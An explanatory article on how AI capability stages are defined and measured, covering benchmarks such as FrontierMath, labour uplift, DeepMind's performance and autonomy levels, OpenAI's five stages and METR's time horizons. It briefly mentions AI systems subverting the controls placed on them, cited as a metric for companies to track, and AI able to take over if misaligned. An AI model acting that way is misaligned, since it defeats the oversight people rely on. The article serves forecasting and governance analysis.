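# How stages of AI capability are defined: task benchmarks, human-equivalent speed and human oversight

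## What capability stages are for and how they can be measured

A capability stage is a named point in the progress of artificial intelligence, together with a test for when AI has reached it. The test can be loose, as with the older term "human-level AI", or precise, as with the newer "succeeds at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours". Most stages begin at a threshold, which is a set value of some measure. Forecasters predict when AI will reach a stage, and companies and governments set duties that apply once it does, so the choice of measure affects both the forecasts and when somebody has to act.

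### What people use stages for

The simplest use of a capability stage is to predict when AI will reach it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey that asked three groups when AI would reach the eight-hour stage on a test by METR. METR rates AI systems by their time horizon, the length of task they can complete at a stated success rate. The median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster (a generalist with a strong forecasting record) 2028, and the median member of the public 2037. All three groups were dating the same event, so the nine-year spread reflects real disagreement.

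Public arguments about AI timelines often lack that common event. The philosopher Toby Ord collects examples in *Broad Timelines* (2026). Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Some of that gap is disagreement about speed, and some may exist only because the two are forecasting different events. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a later interview, lists "Forecasting very different things while using the same words" among common mistakes.

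AI companies also use stages in their published safety frameworks, where they promise stronger safeguards once a model crosses a threshold. A vague test does more harm in such a framework than in a forecast, because the company that must pay for the safeguards usually also judges whether its model has crossed the threshold.

### Three families of measure

Task scores are the most familiar measure of capability. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a stage can begin at a given score, such as 90%. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and their scores are easy to compare, but a score depends on the set-up in which the model is tested. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reports that the OpenAI model scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard testing software and close to full marks with a specially built adapter (99.9%, according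 to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement). A 90% threshold on ARC-AGI-3 would therefore be useful only if it also specified the software.

Some forecasters prefer a capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score but hides how a model's ability varies by field. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra leads the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with 166. It scores 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167.

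A second group of measures compares AI with people by speed, either how fast a system works or how much faster people and whole research programmes move with its help. The 2025 scenario AI 2027 defines several of its stages partly this way. A pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also used speed, asking forecasters how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters.

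The third family is based on how much human direction and checking the work still needs. This is the hardest to quantify, and benchmarks provide little information about it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmark results may not reflect real automation inside AI companies. It proposes that companies track other things, such as how researchers divide their time and how often AI systems subvert the controls on them.

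### One invented system, graded three ways

Suppose an AI company's research team uses a system called Heron. It scores 92% on a coding benchmark and needs 12 minutes for a task that takes a skilled engineer four hours. A typical project used to take the team 100 hours, and Heron can do the tasks that took 60 of those hours. People still do the other 40 hours of work and spend another 12 writing Heron's instructions and reading everything it produces.

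Four quantities follow, and writers on AI progress often mistake one for another.

- **Speed on one task** is 20 times human speed (four hours against 12 minutes).
- **The share of work automated** is 60%.
- **Labour uplift**, the factor by which AI makes its users more productive, is 100 ÷ (40 + 12), or about 1.9. This assumes that people do other work while Heron runs.
- **The progress multiplier**, the factor by which AI capabilities as a whole advance faster, is lower again. If doubling the team's labour raises the pace of progress by only 40%, because computing power for experiments stays the same, the multiplier is just under 1.4.

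Now let a company define an "automated researcher" stage and choose its test.

| Test chosen | Threshold | Heron | Stage reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score | 90% on the benchmark | 92% | Yes |
| Speed on one task | 10 times human speed | 20 times | Yes |
| Progress multiplier | 2 | just under 1.4 | No |
| Human oversight | People check at most a tenth of the output | People check all of it | No |

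Every row describes the same system, Heron. A headline that AI "works 20 times faster than engineers" would be true, and so would a finding that research had sped up by less than 50%.

Making Heron faster would barely help, because nobody is waiting for it. At 40 times human speed, its labour uplift would still be 1.9. If it took over another 20 hours of the team's tasks, and checking time grew in proportion, uplift would rise to about 2.8. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this distinction into a model of AI research. Capability, α, is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, ν, is its output on those tasks per unit of computing power. When the level of AI technology rises by 1%, research input per unit of computing power grows by η% and the human-only share of tasks, 1 − α, shrinks by μ%. These two rates can differ, so measuring either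 efficiency or capability is a poor way to estimate the other.

Real estimates of labour uplift are far less precise than Heron's. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, puts the current uplift in coding at about 2. The evidence behind that figure ranges from 1.04, the low end of a METR study that METR thinks is biased downward, to 4, the average answer in a survey of Anthropic's staff. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), 4 is very likely too high. Even if it were right, the paper calculates, research productivity would rise by only 9% for each point on the ECI, too little for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration. Research needs more than labour, so its output rises less than the workers' productivity does.

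With a progress multiplier of ten, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). That calculation assumes full automation and leaves out possible bottlenecks in computing power and data.

### What makes a good milestone

Steve Newman proposed standards for such tests in *Toward Better AI Milestones*, published by Second Thoughts in 2023. Newman argues that a milestone should be clearly defined, straightforward to evaluate, and indicative of real impact on the economy and society. It should also bear directly on the question of interest rather than an easier one, and it should rule out degenerate solutions, which satisfy the milestone's wording without serving its purpose. Newman's example is a 1984 book by a program called Racter. It would count as the first published fiction by an AI, although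 hardly anyone would have published it if a person had written it.

Most benchmarks fail the third criterion. Chess once looked to researchers like a convenient test of whether a computer could reason, because it seemed to require reasoning and was easy to score. Then search programs won at chess without reasoning about anything else. GPT-4 passed the bar exam but lacked the memory and reliability that legal practice demands. Proxy tests are easy to score because they take place in a closed setting with all the relevant information supplied, but that setting also lets a machine succeed by methods that fail elsewhere. Newman contrasts these tests with driving, a real-world task on which self-driving cars kept falling short of predictions.

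Measures based on real tasks can also be flawed. Suppose the measure is the percentage of open requests on public software projects that an AI can resolve. Once AI can handle a type of request, people use it to clear those requests, leaving only the ones it cannot do. The score therefore stays near zero however good AI becomes. Newman calls such milestones "self-polluting" and admits that most of the proposals in the essay have this or some other flaw. The proposals span all three families: a share of jobs completed, a software project of a given number of hours, and a customer-service system that decides on refunds with no more oversight than a human employee. Only two seemed to meet every criterion, a top result in the Putnam mathematics competition and doing the laundry in a stranger's house. The Putnam is a closed-book exam, which seems inconsistent with the warning about proxies.

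### The measurable milestone and the one that matters

Newman's first criterion is open to challenge. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord compares artificial general intelligence to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can't say at which step they entered it, but they were right to plan for it from below. For planning, Ord deliberately uses a rough threshold, the point where AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, has made half of people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress.

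A reader objected in the essay's comments that these events differ greatly from one another and that people would argue for years over whether any of them had happened. Ord agreed that the choice was vague but defended it. A more precise alternative is the year in which AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. But a forecaster who uses it must then work out how that year relates to the deadline that matters, such as the date by which alignment has to be solved. The forecast would also depend on the hardest 1% of jobs, some of which may stay with people for legal or personal reasons unrelated to the danger. Ord concludes that a "measurable and uncontroversial" milestone is not necessarily the best thing to forecast.

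Ord's reply is convincing for someone planning a career, who needs only a rough date for the right event. It does not apply to a safety duty, because nobody can enforce a threshold without being able to confirm that it has been crossed. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, by Kokotajlo and other forecasters, takes an intermediate position. It acknowledges that time horizon is easier to measure than coding uplift, but gives uplift more weight because the forecasters cannot say what time horizon would correspond to the stage they want to date.

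"Human level" is a poor threshold for risk or basis for a rule, though it is a familiar and convenient shorthand in conversation. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* argues that machines will meet one standard definition, doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, only after the events that deserve attention. An AI system can be dangerous without having every human skill. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* gives the example of a system that cannot physically solve a Rubik's cube but can pay or persuade a person to do it. The label can also overstate a system's effect, since a system exactly as good as one researcher adds about as much as one new hire, unless it is also cheap to run and copy.

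### How fast a fixed score expires

Even a well-made task score soon stops being useful. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, 50 problems that professors and postdoctoral researchers mostly developed through research projects lasting several weeks. The best score at launch was about 5%, according to the Chinese outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！* (2026). Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gives 6.3%, which is consistent with solving three of the 48 problems that Epoch kept private. Epoch suggested on its website at the time that some of the problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades.

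The 48 problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted 14 months. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* newsletter reported that GPT-5 Pro solved six of them, or 13%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* later reported that AI systems had together solved 20 at least once. One of those solutions looks degenerate in Newman's sense, because the model seems to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. In September 2026, Epoch declared the tier saturated after GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before.

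The test changed during this period. In November 2025 Epoch gave models ten times as much text to work with per problem, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In June 2026 it released a revision that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrections and seven removals in Tier 4, which left 43 problems. A flawless mathematician could have lost marks on up to 19 of the original 50, so some of the rise from 5% to 97.6% comes from repairs to the test, but most of it cannot, because the launch score was so low. Traders in Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* at one point put the chance of a score of at least 90% by the end of 2026 at 4%.

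Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks were saturated, meaning that the top models' scores were statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score observed. Older benchmarks were saturated more often. Keeping the test data private did not help prevent saturation, but having experts write the problems did. They divide the gap between the scores of the best and *k*-th best models by its standard error to get *R*, then compute an index, exp(−*R*²), that runs from 0 to 1. To be cautious, they calculate the standard error as if a test of *n* problems had only √*n*.

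量子位 lists three scores on the revised Tier 4: 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.2% for Claude Fable 5 and 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With 41 private problems, two such models count as different under the formula only if their scores are more than about 31 points apart. The first and third models are less than 15 points apart, so all three count as indistinguishable, although the index is only about 0.44, which the paper labels moderate saturation. Epoch based its verdict on the simpler fact that each problem had been solved at least once by an AI.

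Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, explain why this keeps happening. In their model, a test item separates systems best when its difficulty θ is close to the frontier capability *c*, and less well when it is much easier or harder. As *c* rises past a fixed set of problems, one item after another stops separating systems. The shape of the score curve therefore depends on the difficulty levels at which the designers happened to concentrate the items. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* concludes that, as a result, ten points gained early and ten gained late may reflect very different amounts of real progress.

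Epoch has since moved to problems that no mathematician had solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and gave each of five AI systems $300 per problem to prove or disprove them without human help. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored zero, so the new test cannot yet distinguish between those four either.

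## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI: performance and autonomy on separate scales

Stages defined by comparison with people can still make sense after researchers replace a benchmark. In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) proposed a series of such stages for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks. They began with nine existing definitions, from the Turing test to OpenAI's standard of outperforming people at most economically valuable work. They concluded that a definition should cover both how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it can handle. The definition should not depend on how the system works inside or whether anyone has put it to use.

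### The grid

The result is a grid with performance in the rows and generality in the columns.

| Performance level | Threshold | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator | Online marketplace for human labour |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
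| 3: Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Exceptional | 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

The percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English writing is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system reaches a level if it performs at least that well on most cognitive tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or recognising when to ask for help. The chatbots of 2023 could write short essays at the Competent level but were Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, so Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging overall. They considered Competent AGI the closest match to what most people had meant by AGI.

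### Why autonomy has its own scale

The paper uses a separate scale of six levels for how much a system does on its own, which the grid does not record. At level 0 a person does everything. AI serves as a tool at level 1, as a consultant that contributes when asked at level 2, and as an equal collaborator at level 3. At level 4 it leads the work while people give guidance, and at level 5 it works alone.

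Morris and colleagues describe the autonomy levels as "unlocked, but not determined" by capability. A system must be capable enough for a given level of autonomy to work, but people still decide whether to use that level. Even when fully self-driving cars are widely available, people will need cars they can drive themselves for lessons, driving tests and travel in weather that stops the sensors working. The same model can also pose different risks in different roles. People may trust it too much when it acts as a consultant, while misalignment is a greater worry when it acts alone.

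A single scale combining performance and autonomy would not separate a model's ability from a company's choice about how much autonomy to give it. If a company made its model ask permission before each action, the model's level would fall even though its ability had not changed.

### Placing GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a useful test of the grid because its results are strong but uneven. It scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which would surely put it above the 99th percentile of everyone who learned mathematics at school. Its percentile among research mathematicians is harder to know because a sample of them would have to attempt the same problems. The grid compares systems only with skilled adults, but that doesn't settle which of these two groups to use. GPT-6 Astra failed on most of Epoch AI's open conjectures, but this can't count against a Superhuman rating because no mathematician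 had solved those conjectures either.

Another difficulty is deciding what counts as part of the system. GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, for instance, depended heavily on whether it ran with the standard software or a special adapter. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, DeepMind's follow-up to the 2023 paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. They acknowledge that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on the software around it. Their advice would cover an adapter that came with the model, but it is less clear whether it covers one that somebody wrote for a particular test.

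A system's level also depends on what share of tasks it must perform well to count as general. Morris and colleagues say "most" when they define the levels. They later expect the required share to be a "very high percentage", though probably not 100%, but they do not give a figure or propose a benchmark. Suppose a future benchmark contained 100 tasks and GPT-6 Astra matched the median skilled adult on 80 of them. It would be a Competent AGI under a simple majority rule, but under a 90% rule it would remain at Emerging, the same level as ChatGPT in 2023.

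Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object to the two-way split between narrow and general and propose five grades of generality instead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, describes the grades as based on the breadth of tasks an agent has mastered. Five grades make the boundary less abrupt, but somebody still has to choose the tasks used to grade an agent.

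GPT-6 Astra probably reaches the Competent AGI level if "most" means a bare majority, but nobody can confirm this yet. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and the 2023 definition of a general system requires metacognition. DeepMind's leaders seem to require more for AGI. Shane Legg, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis used the phrase "As we near AGI", which implies that it has not arrived, when they introduced the DeepMind Institute, the laboratory's outlet for essays on AGI, in 2026. That November, Genewein's *What comes after AGI?* (2026) still placed AGI at the start of a continuum that leads to superintelligence.

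### OpenAI's five stages

In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had presented its own set of AI capability stages to staff. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the stages as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. OpenAI's leaders told staff that its systems were at the first stage and "on the cusp" of the second.

OpenAI's scale combines ability with role. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) describes a reasoner as solving basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools, which is a performance level. In Quartz's report of the definition, an agent can act for several days on a user's behalf, which is closer to an autonomy level. A modest program can run unattended for days if its job is simple, although the order of the stages suggests that agents must first be good reasoners. An excellent reasoner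 would also not behave like an agent if its owner stopped it after an hour.

The stages also lack a test for whether a system has reached them. The document that Bloomberg reproduced defines innovators as AI that can "aid in invention". Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, describes the same stage as "AI that invents" and places it in the future. A system that settles open conjectures arguably already meets Bloomberg's looser wording. Axios suggested that AI companies might be "transferring their hand-waving from one set of words to another", since "reasoning" may be as hard to define as AGI.

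The lack of a definition of AGI had commercial consequences in 2024. Goldman points out that OpenAI's five stages do not mention AGI, although the company's board had the power to declare that it had been reached, and Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before that point. OpenAI's executives drew up the stages and, according to Quartz, could change them after feedback from employees, investors and the board.

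### Grading autonomy by the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, take DeepMind's separation of performance and autonomy further. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user's involvement, and they treat it as a decision developers can make independently of the agent's capability. Their five levels are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

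"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" illustrates how autonomy can change while capability stays fixed. Its example is one agent, with the same model and tools, handling the same research request at five levels, each named for the user's role. An operator plans the work and runs the searches, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises documents on request. A collaborator divides the tasks with the agent and can take over its share at any time. With a consultant, the agent leads and asks which literature to explore, and the user can comment or pause the work but cannot edit it directly. An approver hears from the agent only when it needs, for example, a password or a sign-off. An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but has no other control.

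The published scales use similar words for different things, and the same number means something different on each.

| Level | AI's role (Morris and colleagues) | User's role (Feng and colleagues) | OpenAI's stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | None | None |
| 1 | Tool | Operator | Chatbots |
| 2 | Consultant | Collaborator | Reasoners |
| 3 | Collaborator | Consultant | Agents |
| 4 | Expert | Approver | Innovators |
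| 5 | Agent | Observer | Organizations |

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at DeepMind thought full autonomy would probably require Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. By June 2025, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* already listed two less capable systems, Voyager and The AI Scientist, at its fully autonomous "observer" level. These examples show that a developer can grant autonomy before a system is ready for it. They don't quite refute the prediction, which concerned successful use and assumed that a fully autonomous system would behave safely without continuous oversight.

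The proposed method of measuring autonomy fits the definition less well. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses a chosen success rate, the testers repeat the tasks with increasing help from a user until it passes, and the amount of help determines its level. This measures how much help an agent needs, which depends largely on its capability. An agent whose developers make it ask for approval might still pass every task alone and be rated fully autonomous. The result also depends on the chosen success rate, because an agent that needs no help to reach 60% may need a lot to reach 95%. Anthropic's later automation levels likewise concern how much human direction a task needs.

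Feng and colleagues also propose that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest autonomy level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would apply to one set of tools and one environment, and the developer would have to renew it if either changed. Feng and colleagues warn that a lower level is not automatically safer, since an agent that can earn money once its user clicks "approve" poses much the same risk as one that earns money without asking. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has since adopted the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

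### Which humans, and who decides

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) asks whether definitions of AGI are precise enough to settle a public dispute. Aguilera Briones gives DeepMind's levels high marks for explicitly requiring generality and for stating what part autonomy plays, but only partial marks for their human comparison, because the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified further. The paper argues that a claim to be better than a human can't be scored until someone states "which human, at what".

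On governance, Aguilera Briones objects that DeepMind wrote the levels and that no outside procedure controls how it may revise them or choose the benchmarks, but does not accuse the laboratory of rating systems to suit itself. The marks are one person's judgement, and other evaluators have not yet tested whether they agree.

DeepMind does have this discretion but has so far used it mildly. It renamed level 4, originally "Virtuoso", without moving the threshold. The choice of comparison group in its 2026 paper matters more. Burnell and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the 2023 paper, divide cognition into ten faculties and compare AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. A system could match the median member of that sample at translation and still be far worse than the median translator. The new approach is stricter about breadth, however,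 since a system that falls below the median on even one faculty has a significant weakness. The 2026 framework does not replace the levels, but "median human performance" means different things in the two papers.

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, dismisses ladders like OpenAI's as descriptive and proposes more exact thresholds based on ten numerical measures, each running from 0 to 1. Generality, for instance, is the share of task families in which a system's average quality exceeds a set threshold. A weighted geometric mean combines the ten measures into one index, so a single low value pulls the whole score down.

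One of the ten measures is autonomy, based on how many actions a system takes without interruption. Including it means that added oversight can lower a system's score even when its abilities stay the same, a problem that DeepMind's separate autonomy scale avoids. Suppose a system scores 0.9 on all ten measures, with equal weights, and its developer then adds approval steps that cut autonomy to 0.1 and change nothing else. The index falls from 0.90 to 0.72.

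### Norming on the whole population

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, argue that "human level" depends on the benchmark and on whoever happened to take it, often graduate students or online volunteers. They propose measuring each capability against the population of the whole world. A question's level is

L = −log_B(p),

where *p* is the share of all people who would answer it correctly and *B* sets the distance between levels. With *B* = 10, one person in ten can answer a level 1 question and one in a hundred a level 2 question.

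Suppose 40% of a student sample can answer a question but only 4% of the world's population could. The question's level is 0.4 if the students are the reference group and 1.4 if humanity is. An AI system that can just manage such questions looks ordinary compared with the students but unusual compared with humanity. A scale like this would also remain usable after AI systems saturate any one benchmark, since a harder test could use the same levels.

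Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues estimate *p*. They collected text-only questions with known human results from five sources, including the international school surveys PISA and TIMSS and the open cognitive tests ICAR. A language model rated each question's demands on 18 scales of capability and knowledge. Language models then predicted how the world's population would do, given the results of the people tested and how they differ from everyone else in age, schooling and other respects.

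To check the predictions, they asked models to predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, such as its younger members. On ICAR, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 for the unadjusted subgroup results. On TIMSS, the errors were 12 to 16 points. The TIMSS predictions correlated with the true results at roughly 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted subgroup results, so the adjustment seems to have made the estimates worse. Extrapolating from a sample to all of humanity is a bigger step than extrapolating from part of a sample to the whole, and there are no true results to check it against.

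The fitted value of *B* also differed between scales. At the assumed value of 10, one person in a thousand reaches level 3. The fitted value was about 5 for knowledge, which puts roughly one person in 130 at that level, and about 32 for handling large volumes of material, which puts one in 33,000 there. Until the scales are corrected for this difference, level 3 can be much rarer in one capability than in another. For comprehension, the value was close to 1, so people found questions rated as harder barely more difficult.

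A world norm, which compares an AI system with all of humanity, would end the argument over who counts as skilled, and a logarithmic scale leaves room at the top for specialists. But a world norm would overrate abilities that are rare without being difficult. Few people can read Estonian, mainly because few have had reason to learn it, so a system that reads it at a child's level would rank above almost everyone. DeepMind's rule would compare the system only with adults who read Estonian, which is more informative for anyone deciding whether to hire a translator.

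## METR's time horizon: task difficulty in hours of human work

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, times skilled people on a set of tasks and then finds the task length, in human working time, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. That length is the system's 50% time horizon. Forecasters have relied heavily on METR's chart of these horizons, and AI 2027 extrapolated it to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive.

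### From t-AGI to a measurement

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) credits the idea of grading AI by human time to the researcher Richard Ngo. In 2023 Ngo proposed replacing the single milestone of AGI with a series of stages. A system is a "t-AGI" if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time *t* to do the task. A one-minute AGI would have to beat them at answering questions about a short text, and a one-month AGI at writing a large software application. Unlike DeepMind's levels, which vary the percentile and don't include time, Ngo's stages vary the time and keep the percentile roughly fixed.

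METR's version covers a much narrower range of work. The 2025 suite had 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, took people a few seconds. A mid-length task, writing a program to convert data between two formats by inferring the rules from examples, took 56 minutes. One of the hardest, making a trading simulator run 30 times faster, took eight hours.

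To measure how long tasks take, METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, gives them the same instructions the AI will get, and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so successful attempts of two and eight hours give a length of four hours. METR then runs an AI agent (a model plus software that lets it use tools and work through many steps) on every task several times, and an automatic scorer marks each run. If a task is scored on a scale, METR sets the pass mark at roughly the level the people achieved.

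METR then fits a logistic curve to the agent's successes and failures:

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here *p* is the agent's probability of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is its 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is 50%. Because the formula uses logarithms, increasing task length from one hour to two changes the bracket by the same amount as increasing it from ten hours to twenty.

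Suppose an agent has a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6. A 30-minute task is a quarter of the horizon, or two halvings, so the chance of success is σ(0.6 × 2) = σ(1.2), or 77%. An eight-hour task is four times the horizon, or two doublings, so the chance is σ(−1.2), or 23%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which *p* is 0.8. The input to σ must then be ln 4, about 1.39, so the task must be 1.39 ÷ 0.6, or about 2.3, halvings shorter than two hours. That is about 24 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. For real models, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

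### What a two-hour horizon means

The hours describe how hard a task is for people, not how long the agent works or how long its owner can safely leave it alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Heron, the hypothetical system that finished a four-hour task in 12 minutes, would get credit for a four-hour task.

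METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a single thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. Its typical long tasks are more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new fault that can be understood only by knowing the earlier ones.

The choice of comparison group matters here as much as it did for DeepMind's percentiles. METR's testers start each task without prior context, like a new hire or a freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on repairs to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. A two-hour horizon measured on contractors could therefore correspond to between 7 and 24 minutes of a maintainer's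 work.

### From seven months per doubling to less than four

The original study covered models released from 2019 to early 2025. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, the oldest model, to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. It doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues calculated that if the trend continued, AI would reach a one-month horizon (167 working hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They noted that o3 lay above the trend line, which suggested that progress had sped up.

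Later data supported that suspicion. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Part of the change came from the new tasks, as the old suite gave 165 and 109 days for the same periods. The new suite lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

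The table gives four of the January estimates, followed by the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 that Cotra (2026) reported in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
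| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, predicted in mid-January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. The long-run trend alone implied a little under 20 hours. By early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative.

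METR published a larger revision on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues evaluated public models on abilities relevant to AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Their update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. If the working week is 40 hours, this result is at the top of the range Cotra had thought likely.

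Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year, while doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it by ten. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* had already reported the tenfold rate after the January release. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of computing budgets. The November figure shows no such slowdown yet.

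### Why the suite ran short of long tasks

To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the agent often fails. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Once a model can do nearly all of them, the fitted curve crosses 50% beyond the longest tasks, and a few results determine where. The upper limit for Opus 4.6 is therefore more than five times the estimate.

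*Time Horizon 1.1* raised the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the lengths of the rest. Human testing on tasks this long is expensive. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the usual number of human attempts at about four per task. Four month-long attempts at one task would take about 670 hours of work, over a quarter of all the human testing time in the original study. Many of these attempts might also fail, and METR bases its measured task lengths only on successful ones.

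The shortage of hard tasks also made the results depend more on the analysts' choices. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that technical settings in the curve-fitting hardly affected the trend. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) later described a mistake in one such setting. Correcting it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the public chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

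Those limits matter when a rule uses the time horizon as a threshold. In March 2026, a rule that took effect at a 50% horizon of eight hours would have applied to Opus 4.6 if it used the central estimate, but not if it used the lower end of the confidence interval, 5.3 hours. The regulator would have had to specify in advance which figure counted.

### Choosing the success rate

A 50% success rate is statistically convenient because the estimated time horizon is most stable where successes and failures are about equally common, but it is too low a standard for most work. Requiring a higher rate shortens the horizon and makes the estimate depend more on the curve the analyst has assumed.

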